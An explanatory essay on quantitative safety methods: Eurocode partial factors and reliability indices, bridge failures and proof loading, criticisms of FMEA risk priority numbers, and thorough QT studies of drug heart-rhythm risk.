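The calculation starts from characteristic values, which are chosen points on a distribution, like the one-in-a-thousand-year loss in the Basel rules. A material's characteristic strength is normally set so that 5% of the material is weaker. The characteristic snow or wind load has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year, which is a return period of 50 years. Such a load is not especially harsh, since the chance of at least one heavier snow load over 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

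Partial factors supply the rest of the margin. The engineer multiplies each characteristic load by one factor and divides the characteristic strength by another. The recommended load factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the structure's own weight, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as snow, wind and people. The strength factors depend on the material. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists 1.0 for steel, 1.3 for timber and 1.5 for concrete in compression.

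Take a steel roof beam that spans 6 metres between two supports. Each metre of it carries 6 kilonewtons of permanent load and a characteristic snow load of 9 kilonewtons. (A kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms.) The check then goes as follows:

design load = 1.35 × 6 + 1.5 × 9 = 21.6 kilonewtons per metre

bending moment = 21.6 × 6² / 8 = 97 kilonewton-metres

The bending moment measures how hard the load bends the beam at its middle. A standard beam 240 millimetres deep, in an ordinary grade of steel, has a calculated resistance of 101, so it passes. The next size down has a resistance of 78 and fails, but it would pass without the load factors, because the moment would then be 67.5. A full design would also check the beam for shear, sideways buckling and sagging.

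The margin for weak steel comes from the nominal strength and the bending formula, since the steel factor is only 1.0. According to Köhler and colleagues, only about 0.01% of steel is weaker than the nominal strength used in the calculation, and steel beams resist bending about 15% better on average than the formula predicts. On their figures, an average beam of this size would resist about 140.

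If wind also pressed down on the roof, the engineer would add only 60% of the characteristic wind load, because the heaviest snow and the strongest wind are unlikely to coincide.

### The reliability index

The beam check gives a pass or a fail. To estimate how likely a structure is to fail, engineers treat both its strength R and the greatest load S it will meet as random. If both follow normal distributions and are independent, so does the difference R − S, and the structure fails if that difference is below zero. The reliability index is the number of standard deviations between the average difference and zero:

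reliability index = (mean R − mean S) / √(variance of R + variance of S)

failure probability = Φ(−reliability index)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, written N in the Basel formula. Suppose strength has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, and the greatest load in 50 years has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 17. The index is then 100 / √(400 + 289) = 3.8, which gives a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

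This is also the Eurocode's target for ordinary buildings over 50 years. CEN recommends different minimum values according to how much harm a failure would do:

| Type of structure | Index over 50 years | Implied failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Farm buildings that people rarely enter, greenhouses | 3.3 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Homes and offices | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 |

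The targets apply to single members, such as a beam or a column, not to whole buildings. The one-year target for homes and offices is a reliability index of 4.7, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million. For permanent damage that endangers no one, such as lasting sag, the 50-year target is only 1.5, or a probability of about 7%.

### How code writers set the factors

Engineers can derive partial factors from a target index, here 3.8. CEN places the design strength 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04 standard deviations below the mean strength, and the design load 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66 standard deviations above the mean load. In the example, the design strength is 139 and the characteristic strength, which 5% of members fall below, is 167, so the strength factor is 167 / 139 = 1.20. The design load is 145 and the load with a 2% chance of being exceeded each year is 94, so the load factor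 is 145 / 94 = 1.54, close to the Eurocode's 1.5.

The fixed multipliers 0.8 and 0.7 are slightly cautious here. The design load of 145 exceeds the design strength of 139, so the member would narrowly fail the check even though its reliability index meets the target.

However, CEN acknowledges that code writers chose most of the Eurocode's factors mainly to match a long tradition of building, rather than through a calculation like this. They later used statistics to compare the resulting designs with the target and adjust the factors.

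Köhler and colleagues calculated the reliability index for 810 design cases, covering steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations under different mixes of load. The Eurocodes let each country choose among three rules for combining loads. The average index, weighted towards common types of structure, was 3.74 under the simplest rule and 3.51 and 3.48 under the other two. Under the simplest rule, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of 1 in 120 and 1 in 290,000. Two designs that pass the same check can therefore differ more than 2,000-fold in calculated risk.

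The spread arises partly because all variable loads share the factor of 1.5, although some are much harder to predict than others. Köhler and colleagues chose separate factors to bring every case as near to 3.8 as possible: 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.60 for floor loads, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. These factors, which they call preliminary, reduced the standard deviation of the index from 0.46 to 0.24. With them, the roof beam would need a resistance of 127 instead of 97, and the 240-millimetre beam would fail the check.

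### Why the probabilities are notional

CEN says the calculated failure probabilities need not match actual failure rates. It describes them as "only notional values" for calibrating codes and comparing structures. Small errors in the inputs can change the result greatly. If the average strength in the example were 180 instead of 200, the failure probability would be more than 16 times as high. The calculation also depends on the far tails of the distributions, where there are few measurements.

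A more basic reason is that the calculation leaves out human error. Suppose, for illustration, that one beam in 1,000 has a design or construction mistake that halves its average strength. Its average strength then equals the average load, so it has about a 50% chance of failing. Such mistakes would add about 50 failures per 100,000 beams to the seven that the calculation predicts. Finding them would help much more than using a larger load factor, which would help only a little.

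By one Dutch estimate, human error causes about 90% of structural collapses. The Eurocode addresses human error through supervision, much as the standard for shutdown systems relies on good procedures to prevent design errors. The designers of a greenhouse may check their own work, but a colleague should check the design of an office building, and a separate organization should check the design of a concert hall.

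### Calculated probabilities and actual collapses

*Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) compares failure probabilities calculated in 21 publications with records of collapses around the world. With earthquakes and floods excluded, the median calculated probability was 10.6 per million buildings a year, about three times the observed collapse rate of 3.3 per million.

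Including earthquakes and floods raises the median calculated probability to 600 per million. Proske and Schmid estimate that these disasters multiply the observed rate by 3 to 20. That would make the observed rate 10 to 66 per million, and the calculated probability 9 to 60 times as high. Their published range is 10 to 700 per million, which would make the minimum ratio much lower. But the upper figure appears to be an error, because their own yearly counts of buildings destroyed by earthquakes give at most 88 per million.

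In Proske (2023), *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, the comparison extends to other structures:

| Type of structure | Calculated failures per million a year | Observed collapses per million a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 200 | 117 | 1.7 |
| Dams | 346 | 302 | 1.1 |
| Tunnels | 530 | 215 | 2.5 |
| Buildings | 10.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Nuclear power plants | 20.4 | 23.1 | 0.9 |

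Proske attributes the gap to "implicit safety", which comes from quality control and cautious assumptions, and suggests that engineers could take it into account when they assess existing structures.

The agreement is closer than one would expect, and some of it is probably luck. The published calculations don't cover a representative sample of buildings, and the annual failure probabilities they give range from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 10¹⁹. A calculated failure means that the load exceeds the strength at one point in one member, which may not cause the structure to collapse. Cautious assumptions raise the calculated figures, while leaving out human error lowers most of them, so the medians can agree even if the calculations are wrong about why structures fail. An average margin across all bridges is therefore weak evidence that any particular bridge is safe.

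The observed rates also differ greatly between countries. Proske and Schmid found worryingly high rates in some developing countries, which people often attribute to human error and lack of training. They argue that if this explanation is right, a safety concept that excludes human error is of limited use in those countries.

It is also hard to tell from actual collapses which code is better. Countries have used the Eurocodes' three load rules for about 20 years, and Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence that any of them has led to more failures. But if mistakes and floods cause most collapses, a moderate difference in the safety margin for ordinary loads would barely change the total number of collapses.

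### What brings bridges down

*Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (Wardhana and Hadipriono, 2003) examined more than 500 failures between 1989 and 2000. The bridges were 52.5 years old on average. Floods and scour, in which moving water carries away the soil around the foundations, caused almost 53% of the failures, partly because of severe flooding in 1993. Overloading and collisions with trucks, ships and trains caused another 20%. Water also caused around half of the failures in the database used for the later *Review of Hydraulic Bridge Failures*.

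These percentages are shares of failures, not failure rates. In one US state, about one bridge in 4,700 failed each year over a 25-year period, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 6,900 to one in 2,700. That is about 210 per million, more than 160 times the Eurocode's yearly target for a single member. The comparison is loose, because many of the bridges were old and none had been designed to the Eurocodes, but it shows that a bridge's overall risk may depend little on the strength of its beams.

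Engineers assess the danger from water, with mixed results. Among nearly 100 US bridges that collapsed, 57% of those brought down by water had foundations rated as stable. The ratings could still be useful, because if most bridges have good ratings, most collapses can happen to well-rated bridges even when poorly rated ones are much more likely to fail. To judge the ratings, we would need the collapse rate in each group. A collapse rate is available for bridges in poor structural condition. About one in 1,200 of them collapses each year, four times the overall rate in the state above.

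According to Bridgeweb, US risk assessments generally assume that a bridge may collapse in a 100-year flood. Researchers at Stanford and Virginia Tech found that this underestimates the risk, it reports. Other river flows can also destroy bridges. A bridge that collapses in a 50-year flood, for example, faces that danger twice as often as the assessment assumes.

### Proof loading

Engineers can replace some assumptions about an existing bridge's strength with a direct test called proof loading. They put a known heavy load on the bridge, often trucks or weights, and see whether it holds. They usually add the load in steps, measure how far the bridge bends, and stop if it begins to crack or fails to spring back.

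A bridge that holds must be stronger than the load it carried. The engineers can therefore cut off the part of the strength distribution below that load and scale up the rest so that it again adds up to 100%:

new failure probability = P(R is below S and above the proof load) / P(R is above the proof load)

The table applies this to the earlier example, with an average strength of 200 and an average 50-year load of 100. In the last row the strength is much less certain, as it might be for an old bridge with missing drawings. The proof load includes the bridge's own weight.

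| Standard deviation of strength | Proof load | Chance that the bridge is too weak for the test | Failures per 100,000 without the test | Failures per 100,000 after passing | Index after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 130 | 1 in 4,300 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 150 | 1 in 160 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 170 | 1 in 15 | 7.0 | 0.06 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 150 | 1 in 9 | 1,070 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

A heavier proof load rules out more of the possible low strengths but is more likely to break the bridge. For the bridge whose strength is well known, a proof load of 150 makes little sense, because it would overload one such bridge in 160, while only one in 14,000 would fail in the next 50 years without the test. The test is far more useful for the bridge whose strength is uncertain. Passing it raises that bridge's reliability index from 2.3, well short of the target, to 3.9. The owner could then avoid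 replacing a sound bridge, but there is a one-in-nine chance that the bridge is too weak for the test.

Proske notes that load tests on real structures can also reveal reserves of strength. Engineers derive their formulas from laboratory tests on isolated parts, whereas in a real bridge the deck and other parts help the beams carry the load.

The calculation assumes that the test leaves the bridge as strong as before. But a heavy load can start unseen cracks, so a bridge may pass the test and still come out weaker. Corrosion and fatigue also continue after the test, so the result gradually goes out of date. Floods destroy most of the US bridges that fail, and parking trucks on the deck does not test whether the foundations would survive one.

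### The new Eurocodes

The second generation of Eurocodes splits EN 1990 into one part for new structures and another, EN 1990-2, for assessing existing ones, according to *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025), a presentation from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. CEN's draft of the second part, *prEN 1990-2* (2024), has a section on updating the assumed loads, material strengths and dimensions with information about the actual structure. An engineer can then assess an old bridge based on its current state instead of treating it as a new design.

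Standards Norway's *Next generation Eurocodes (second-generation)* reports that the new codes also leave fewer values for each country to set and have better rules on robustness, the ability of a structure to survive local damage without collapsing. Robustness helps with failures that the reliability index omits, because a building that can survive losing a column is safer whether the cause is a truck or a design mistake. Countries still have to choose among the three load rules. According to BSI's *Eurocodes from European ambition to the next generation of structural standards*, publication runs from 2023 to 2027, and both generations will be available until 2028.

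## Scoring failure modes by severity and occurrence

Building codes can be based on decades of measurements of snow, wind and steel, but a team designing a new car part or hospital procedure often has no failure records and must rely on its members' judgment. Many such teams use failure modes and effects analysis. They list the ways a product or process could fail, called failure modes, and score each one to decide what to fix first. *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Flaig, 2015) traces the method to a US military procedure of 1949.

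The team maps the process step by step and notes what could go wrong at each step, why, and with what effect. It then gives every failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen, which is in effect a guess at a base rate. Detection is how hard the failure would be to catch in time, so the failures that are easiest to miss score 10. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number:

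risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team starts with the highest numbers. Suppose a carmaker is worried about a brake hose that might burst and a door panel that might rattle (both invented):

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hose bursts | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Door panel rattles | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |

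The two failures get the same priority, but on one common scale an occurrence score of 2 means one car in 150,000 and a score of 6 means one in 80. In a million cars, about seven hoses would burst and 12,500 panels would rattle. If the company multiplied actual probabilities by losses, as banks do for expected loss, the two failures would have equal priority only if a burst hose did 1,875 times as much harm as a rattle. The risk priority number is calculated as if a burst hose were three times as bad as a rattle and a rattle were three times as common.

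### The objection to multiplying ranks

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (Bowles, 2005) and *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) both criticize the calculation because the scores it multiplies are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Wheeler, a statistician, explains that multiplication makes sense only for quantities with equal steps and a true zero, such as lengths or costs.

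The scores are ranks, so the carmaker could renumber the levels in any way that preserves their order without changing what the ranks mean. But renumbering can change the products, and therefore the priorities. If the carmaker squared every severity score, the burst hose would get 81 × 2 × 3 = 486 and the rattle 9 × 6 × 3 = 162. If it squared the occurrence scores instead, the hose would get 108 and the rattle 324.

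The products are also unevenly spaced. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and none is a multiple of 11. The five highest are 1,000, 900, 810, 800 and 729. Many different failures share a number. For example, 24 combinations of scores give 120. Wheeler used the car industry's manual to look up what the combinations that give 360 mean. One was a dangerous failure that occurs without warning in one car in three, though engineers have a moderately high chance of catching it at the design stage. Another was a flaw in fit and finish that is equally common but impossible to catch at that stage.

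A one-point change can also reverse a ranking. A failure mode with scores of 9, 3 and 8 gets 216 and ranks above one with scores of 3, 8 and 8, which gets 192. Few people could defend the difference between a 3 and a 4 with much confidence, but if one team member persuades the others to raise the second failure mode's severity from 3 to 4, its number rises to 256 and it ranks above the first.

### An aid to judgment

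Practitioners reply that the number was never meant to measure risk. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, quote guidance for radiotherapy departments that the number should "direct attention" to the failures that most need managing. William Levinson, commenting on Wheeler's column, called the number "an aid to engineering judgment and not a substitute for it" and added that any failure that could kill or injure someone demands attention whatever its other scores. Another reader, Christopher Vallee, defended including frequency. He wrote that people naturally worry more about work at 1,000 feet than at 10 feet, but that the effort should go to the work at 10 feet if it causes 60 incidents a month.

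Levinson's rule would give the brake hose priority, but only by overriding the product of the three scores and going back to the severity score. Vallee's team has counted its incidents, so it doesn't need a score to know which job injures more people. Wheeler conceded that before production starts, when there are no data, working through the analysis "beats the alternative of doing nothing". He would keep the three scores but stop multiplying them.

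In practice, teams often use the number as a cut-off, not just to direct attention. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of work in children's hospitals, lists high-risk cut-offs of 65, 150 and 212.5, though the scales also differed. In 2026, *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* used a cut-off of 100, partly to keep the list of failure modes manageable. A cut-off is a sensible way to ration staff time, but a failure mode just below it may get no further review.

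### Comparing teams with one another

If the number is meant to show which failures need attention, two competent teams should pick out much the same ones. In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) tested this with 14 staff from two English teaching hospitals, split into two teams of seven that each included at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. Both teams analysed how the hospitals used vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. They followed the same rules, and each team held four 90-minute meetings.

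| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes listed | 50 | 50 |
| Lowest and highest number | 12 and 168 | 32 and 576 |
| Total for the 17 failure modes on both lists | 1,165 | 4,518 |
| Failure modes scoring 168 or more | 3 | 34 |

The teams drew similar maps of the process, but only 17 failure modes appeared on both lists, and the teams gave none of them the same score. One team scored giving the drug to the wrong patient at 12, and the other scored it at 168. The second team generally gave higher scores, which would not matter if both teams had ranked the failure modes in the same order, but their top fives had no failure modes in common. With a cut-off of 200, the first team would have had nothing to fix.

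We cannot tell from one pair of teams how large such differences usually are, and these two had different expertise. The second included four pharmacists, while only the first had a laboratory manager. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues, 2021) removed one source of disagreement by giving everyone the same list. Thirteen staff at two US cancer centres scored 87 ways in which treatment with a whole-body irradiation machine could go wrong, though some left out items they could not judge. The centres' top 20s had six failure modes in common, whereas two lists of 20 drawn at random from the 87 would share between four and five on average.

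Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how each centre works. If they are right, both lists could be correct. But differences between centres cannot explain the gap between professions at a single centre, where the physicists' numbers averaged 82 and those of the radiation therapists, who treat the patients, averaged 10.

### Comparing scores with recorded incidents

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the two antibiotic teams' results with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the nine they had not foreseen were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the reports.

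The teams expected most of the failures they identified to happen at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. It is hard to say who was closer, because hospital staff report only a small part of what goes wrong, about 6% of adverse events in one comparison with patients' records. Under-reporting doesn't explain the missing doses, though, since those incidents were in the database.

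The teams also mostly scored severity at 5 to 7 out of 10, while the reported incidents had caused minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest the teams may have been imagining the worst effects. If so, they exaggerated the risk by multiplying the harm of a bad case by the frequency of all cases, most of which were harmless.

At a German university hospital, Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, connected the analysis directly to incident reporting. Staff who reported a problem first saw a list of 23 predicted failure modes and picked the one that matched, or opened a new issue. In 15 months they sent 304 reports, of which 133 were relevant to the analysis:

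- 91 reports matched 11 of the predicted failure modes.
- The other 12 predicted failure modes never came up.
- The remaining 42 reports led the department to add 16 new failure modes.

The new failure modes had risk priority numbers similar to those of the old ones, so the problems the original team missed were not all trivial. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that the analysis at a British lung radiotherapy department had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents. In all three studies, roughly a third or more of the relevant incidents were of kinds the team had not listed, so no scoring formula could have helped with them.

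Kornek and colleagues also used the reports to test the occurrence scores. They raised one score and could not disprove the other 22. Because they expected under-reporting, they had decided in advance never to lower a score, so the test could only detect scores that were too low.

Failure mode and effect analysis takes a lot of time. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a 2026 study of hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 analyses in six months and completed eight. Of the other eleven, seven were not completed because the participants were too busy.

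### The action priority table

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the three scores with a table. Teams still score severity, occurrence and detection, but then look up the combination in the table, which assigns a high, medium or low action priority. The table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. Teams must act on a high priority and should act on a medium one, while action on a low one is optional.

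The table preserves the combination of scores, which is lost when the scores are multiplied. The people who wrote it could judge each combination directly, without assuming that a 6 is twice a 3. The categories are also fixed, so adding a failure mode to the list doesn't change the priority of the others, as it can when a team picks the top quarter of its risk priority numbers.

*Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. Nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres scored 63 failure modes and pooled their scores in three ways. The older method selected the failure modes with risk priority numbers in the top quarter, plus any with a severity of 8 or more.

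| How the nine sets of scores were pooled | Selected by action priority (high or medium) | Selected by the older method |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each score | 8 | 24 |
| Highest of each score | 38 | 30 |
| Highest severity, lowest occurrence, average detection | 7 | 30 |

With the third way of pooling, two failure modes had the same risk priority number, 120, but the table gave one a medium priority and the other a low one. Rangel and colleagues prefer the table, which took them less than half the time, and think it is less sensitive to differences between scorers. Their counts do not support the claim about sensitivity, since the number of failure modes the table selects rises from 8 to 38 when the pooling changes. The older method's count could hardly change, because a quarter of the list always qualifies.

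Although the table puts severity first, it gave a low priority to 16 failure modes with a severity of 8 or more, including a collision between the machine and a patient. This may be right if these failures are rare enough, but the pooling used the lowest of nine opinions about how often they occur. Rangel and colleagues had no incident data to check the result against and recommend that comparison as the next step.

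Wheeler's own alternative is to write the three scores as a three-digit code, with severity first, and sort the codes from highest to lowest. The brake hose becomes 923 and the rattle 363, so the hose comes first. But as one of his readers noticed, 811 also outranks 799, so a rare and easily caught failure ranks above a very common, hard-to-detect one that is nearly as severe.

### Criticality analysis with measured rates

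Engineers who have failure rates can do without the scores. PTC's *Criticality Analysis*, a guide to reliability software, notes that analysts generally take a quantitative approach when they have such data and a qualitative one, such as the risk priority number, when they do not. The 1980 version of the US military standard calculates the criticality of each failure mode as:

criticality = failure rate × share of failures that take this form × chance that this form causes the stated harm × operating time

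The shutdown valves in the Norwegian records had 2.3 hidden dangerous failures per million hours, and 45% of these were failures to close. With yearly tests, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for six months on average. If emergencies come once in ten years, there is about a 5% chance of one during those months. The criticality for one year is then 0.0000023 × 0.45 × 0.05 × 8,760 = 0.00045, or about one failed shutdown a year per 2,200 valves.

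This number has a unit, unlike the risk priority number. Doubling it means twice as many expected failures, and a plant can compare the number with its records. The analyst adds up criticalities only within a severity category, so a large number of minor leaks cannot hide a possible explosion.

Flaig proposes measuring severity in money. His formula multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and divides the result by 11 minus the detection score. Cost and probability are real quantities, but the detection score is still a rank. Lowering it from 10 to 5 cuts the calculated risk to a sixth, although nobody has shown that the better check catches five out of six failures.

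Detection can be measured, however, if two people check the same work. At a US cancer clinic, Kim and colleagues counted dose calculation errors in 2,358 treatment plans. The first check caught eight and the second caught two more. If both checks catch the same share of the errors that reach them, the second caught 2/8 as many because only 2/8 of the errors got past the first. Each check therefore misses about 25% of errors. That implies a total of about 8 / 0.75 = 11 errors, in roughly 0.5% of plans, and about 6% of errors would get past both checks.

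A national expert panel had estimated that such errors occur in 0.15% of plans and that 2% of them go unnoticed. The clinic's figures imply an unnoticed error in about one plan in 3,300, while the panel's imply one in 33,000. This tenfold gap shrinks on the ten-point scales, where the clinic's scores multiply to 36 (6 × 6) and the panel's to 21 (4.4 × 4.7). The clinic caught only ten errors, so the difference in detection could be due to chance, but Kim and colleagues think the panel's occurrence score is unlikely to fit their clinic.

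Teams often have no measured failure rates for a new design, but they can still score severity and occurrence separately. One method in PTC's *Criticality Assessment Methods* gives rank 1 to every failure mode that no other outranks on both severity and occurrence, then sets those aside and repeats the process to assign rank 2. This uses only the order of the scores, so the objection to multiplying ranks does not apply. The burst hose and the rattle would both get rank 1, and the carmaker would still have to decide whether to start with seven burst hoses or 12,500 rattling doors.

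## Thorough QT studies: testing heart rhythm effects at high doses

A team that scores failure modes has to guess how often a rare one will happen. Drug companies have a similar problem with torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm that some medicines cause in a very small share of patients. They give healthy volunteers an unusually high dose and measure a change in the heartbeat that tends to come before torsade, rather than guess how often it will occur.

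The change is in the QT interval. An electrical signal makes the heart's main pumping chambers contract, and the muscle cells must then recharge before the next beat. The QT interval, measured on an electrocardiogram (ECG), runs from the start of the signal to the end of the recharging and usually lasts around 400 milliseconds. A drug that slows the recharging lengthens the interval and makes torsade more likely. Torsade can turn into ventricular fibrillation and cause sudden death.

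Terfenadine, a popular hay fever drug, is the clearest example. The liver normally breaks down almost all of it before it can reach the heart, so at the usual dose it lengthened the QT interval only slightly. But some patients also took the antifungal ketoconazole or the antibiotic erythromycin, which block the liver enzyme responsible. Terfenadine then built up in their blood, and some of them died. The drug left the US market in 1998. *Iatrogenic QT Abnormalities and Fatal Arrhythmias* lists four more non-heart drugs that were taken off the market or restricted because of such deaths: the antihistamine astemizole, the digestive drug cisapride, the antibiotic grepafloxacin and the antipsychotic sertindole.

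Regulators and drug companies responded through ICH, the international body where they agree on common guidelines. Its guideline E14, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), calls for a dedicated trial, the thorough QT study, for most new drugs that enter the bloodstream.

### Why trials measure a surrogate

Suppose a drug causes torsade in one in 10,000 patients (an invented figure). A company that tested it on 3,000 people would have a 74% chance of seeing no cases. By the 3/n rule, it would need 30,000 patients without a case to rule out a higher rate. ICH warns that torsade very rarely appears in trials, even of drugs that clearly cause it, so the absence of cases in a trial does not show that a drug is free of the risk.

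Torsades de pointes is rare in ordinary medical care too. *Prescribed drugs and comorbidities as risk factors for Torsades de Pointes arrhythmia* (Andersson, Fastbom and colleagues, 2026) reports 762 patients with a first diagnosis in Sweden over 12 years, or about 64 a year in a country of nearly ten million people.

Every volunteer has a QT interval, so a few dozen people are enough to detect a change of a few milliseconds. The QT interval is a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest, and ICH calls it imperfect. Drugs that lengthen the average interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause torsade, although the risk may be too small to detect. The evidence is inconclusive for drugs that lengthen it by between 5 and 20 milliseconds. Drugs that lengthen it by more than 20 milliseconds are much more likely to be dangerous.

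### Four treatments

*No QTcF Prolongation with Sepiapterin* (2026) describes a typical study of sepiapterin, a drug for the inherited disease phenylketonuria. The study assigned each of 32 healthy volunteers four treatments in random order: an ordinary dose, a double dose, a placebo and the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which is known to lengthen the QT interval slightly.

The placebo is necessary because the interval also varies with posture, meals and the time of day. If it rises by 9 milliseconds after the drug and by 3 at the same hour after the placebo, the drug's effect is 6 milliseconds.

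The interval also shortens when the heart beats faster, so analysts convert it to its expected value at 60 beats a minute, called QTc. Fridericia's formula, the usual choice, divides the interval by the cube root of the time between beats in seconds. Bazett's older formula uses the square root, which corrects too much at high heart rates. Suppose a drug raises the heart rate from 60 to 75 and has no other effect. If Fridericia's formula is right, an interval of 400 milliseconds shortens to 371. Bazett's formula would convert this to 415 instead of 400 and make the drug look dangerous. Companies no longer need to submit results with Bazett's formula, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022), a set of questions and answers on the guideline.

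### Choosing the high dose

The high dose should cover what the guideline calls high clinical exposure. This is the average peak concentration in the blood when patients take the maximum recommended dose under whichever condition raises the concentration most. That condition might be a meal, an interaction with another drug, or poor kidney or liver function.

ICH gives the example of a hypothetical drug that patients take at 50 milligrams a day. Taking it with the antifungal itraconazole raises its peak concentration 2.7-fold, to 291 nanograms per millilitre, which is the high clinical exposure. A single 250-milligram dose produces a peak of 524 in volunteers, 1.8 times the high clinical exposure and almost five times the ordinary peak. In a second hypothetical example, severe kidney disease doubles the concentration. In a real study, *Evaluation of the Effect of Momelotinib on Cardiac Repolarization*,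 volunteers took four times the approved dose because this produced higher concentrations than any seen in drug interaction studies.

A drug company can measure how much an interaction raises the concentration, but only if it knows which interactions to look for. The definition also covers only the single worst factor. If severe kidney disease also doubled the concentration of the first hypothetical drug, a patient with both the interaction and the kidney disease would reach 5.4 times the ordinary peak, more than the study covered. Reviewers can ask for combinations of factors. *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assumed both severe kidney disease and a meal when it assessed nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Paxlovid.

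The study tests high doses, but ICH suggests excluding the people at greatest risk of torsade until the drug's effect is known. These include people with heart failure, low potassium or an already long QT interval.

### The 10-millisecond rule

A drug passes if the upper bound of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for its largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. ICH chose this limit to be reasonably sure that the true average effect is no more than about 5 milliseconds.

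If the average effect is 5 milliseconds with a standard error of 2, the upper bound is 5 + 1.645 × 2 = 8.3, and the drug passes. With a standard error of 3.5, the bound is 10.8 and the same drug fails. Noisy data make a harmless drug more likely to fail, so companies have a reason to measure carefully.

Some errors, however, help a drug pass. If the staff record ECGs at the wrong times, or the software misses small changes, every effect may look close to zero. Moxifloxacin serves as a positive control to catch such errors. The study must find a statistically significant effect of moxifloxacin and show that it could detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds. It can show this with a lower confidence bound for moxifloxacin above 5 milliseconds. The size and timing of the effect should also resemble what earlier studies found. If the study does not detect moxifloxacin's effect, a negative result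 for the new drug is only weak evidence that the drug has no effect.

Sepiapterin passed easily. At the high dose, the estimated effect was −2.1 milliseconds, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.4 to −0.8. (The upper end of a two-sided 90% interval is the same as a one-sided 95% bound.)

A drug that fails can still reach the market. The company usually has to record more ECGs in later trials, and EMA gives examples of how many:

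| Result of the QT study | Patients likely to have that effect | ECG monitoring in later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Passes at the ordinary dose, average effect of 10 to 20 ms at the high dose | Almost none | Routine |
| Same | A group that doctors can identify | Intensive for that group |
| Same | Some, but nobody can tell which | Intensive for everyone in the final trials |
| Fails at the ordinary dose, average effect below 20 ms | All | Intensive for everyone in the final trials |
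| Average effect above 20 ms at the ordinary dose | All | Intensive in mid-stage trials too, possibly with 24-hour recordings |

The same high-dose result can therefore lead to more or less work, depending on how many patients will reach that concentration. Intensive monitoring is used to find individuals whose QTc exceeds 500 milliseconds or rises by more than 60 milliseconds, because an average can hide them. Regulators may also require label warnings, or refuse approval if the effect is large and existing drugs work well enough.

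### Using the concentration

The original method estimates the drug's effect separately at each time point and applies the rule to the largest estimate. This exaggerates small effects. If a drug had no effect, the largest of ten estimates with independent errors and standard errors of 2 milliseconds would average about 3 milliseconds.

Concentration-QT analysis uses all the measurements together. The analyst pairs each ECG with a blood sample taken at about the same time and, in the simplest version, fits a straight line:

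effect on QTc = intercept + slope × concentration

For the anti-nausea drug ondansetron, one study found that the QT interval lengthened by 0.033 milliseconds for each nanogram-per-millilitre increase in the drug's concentration. The predicted effect was 9.7 milliseconds at 284 nanograms per millilitre. If another drug raised the concentration to 400, the predicted effect would be about 13.5 milliseconds. Predicting the effect from concentration also requires fewer people. Ji and colleagues report that the median thorough QT study that relied on this method was 35% to 67% smaller, depending on the design.

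Companies already give volunteers increasing doses in the first human trials. If they also record good ECGs, they may not need a separate QT study. These early trials rarely include moxifloxacin, which is acceptable if they test concentrations of at least about twice the high clinical exposure. If the effect is proportional to concentration, a drug that lengthens the QT interval by 10 milliseconds at high clinical exposure would lengthen it by 20 at twice that level, which a competent study should detect.

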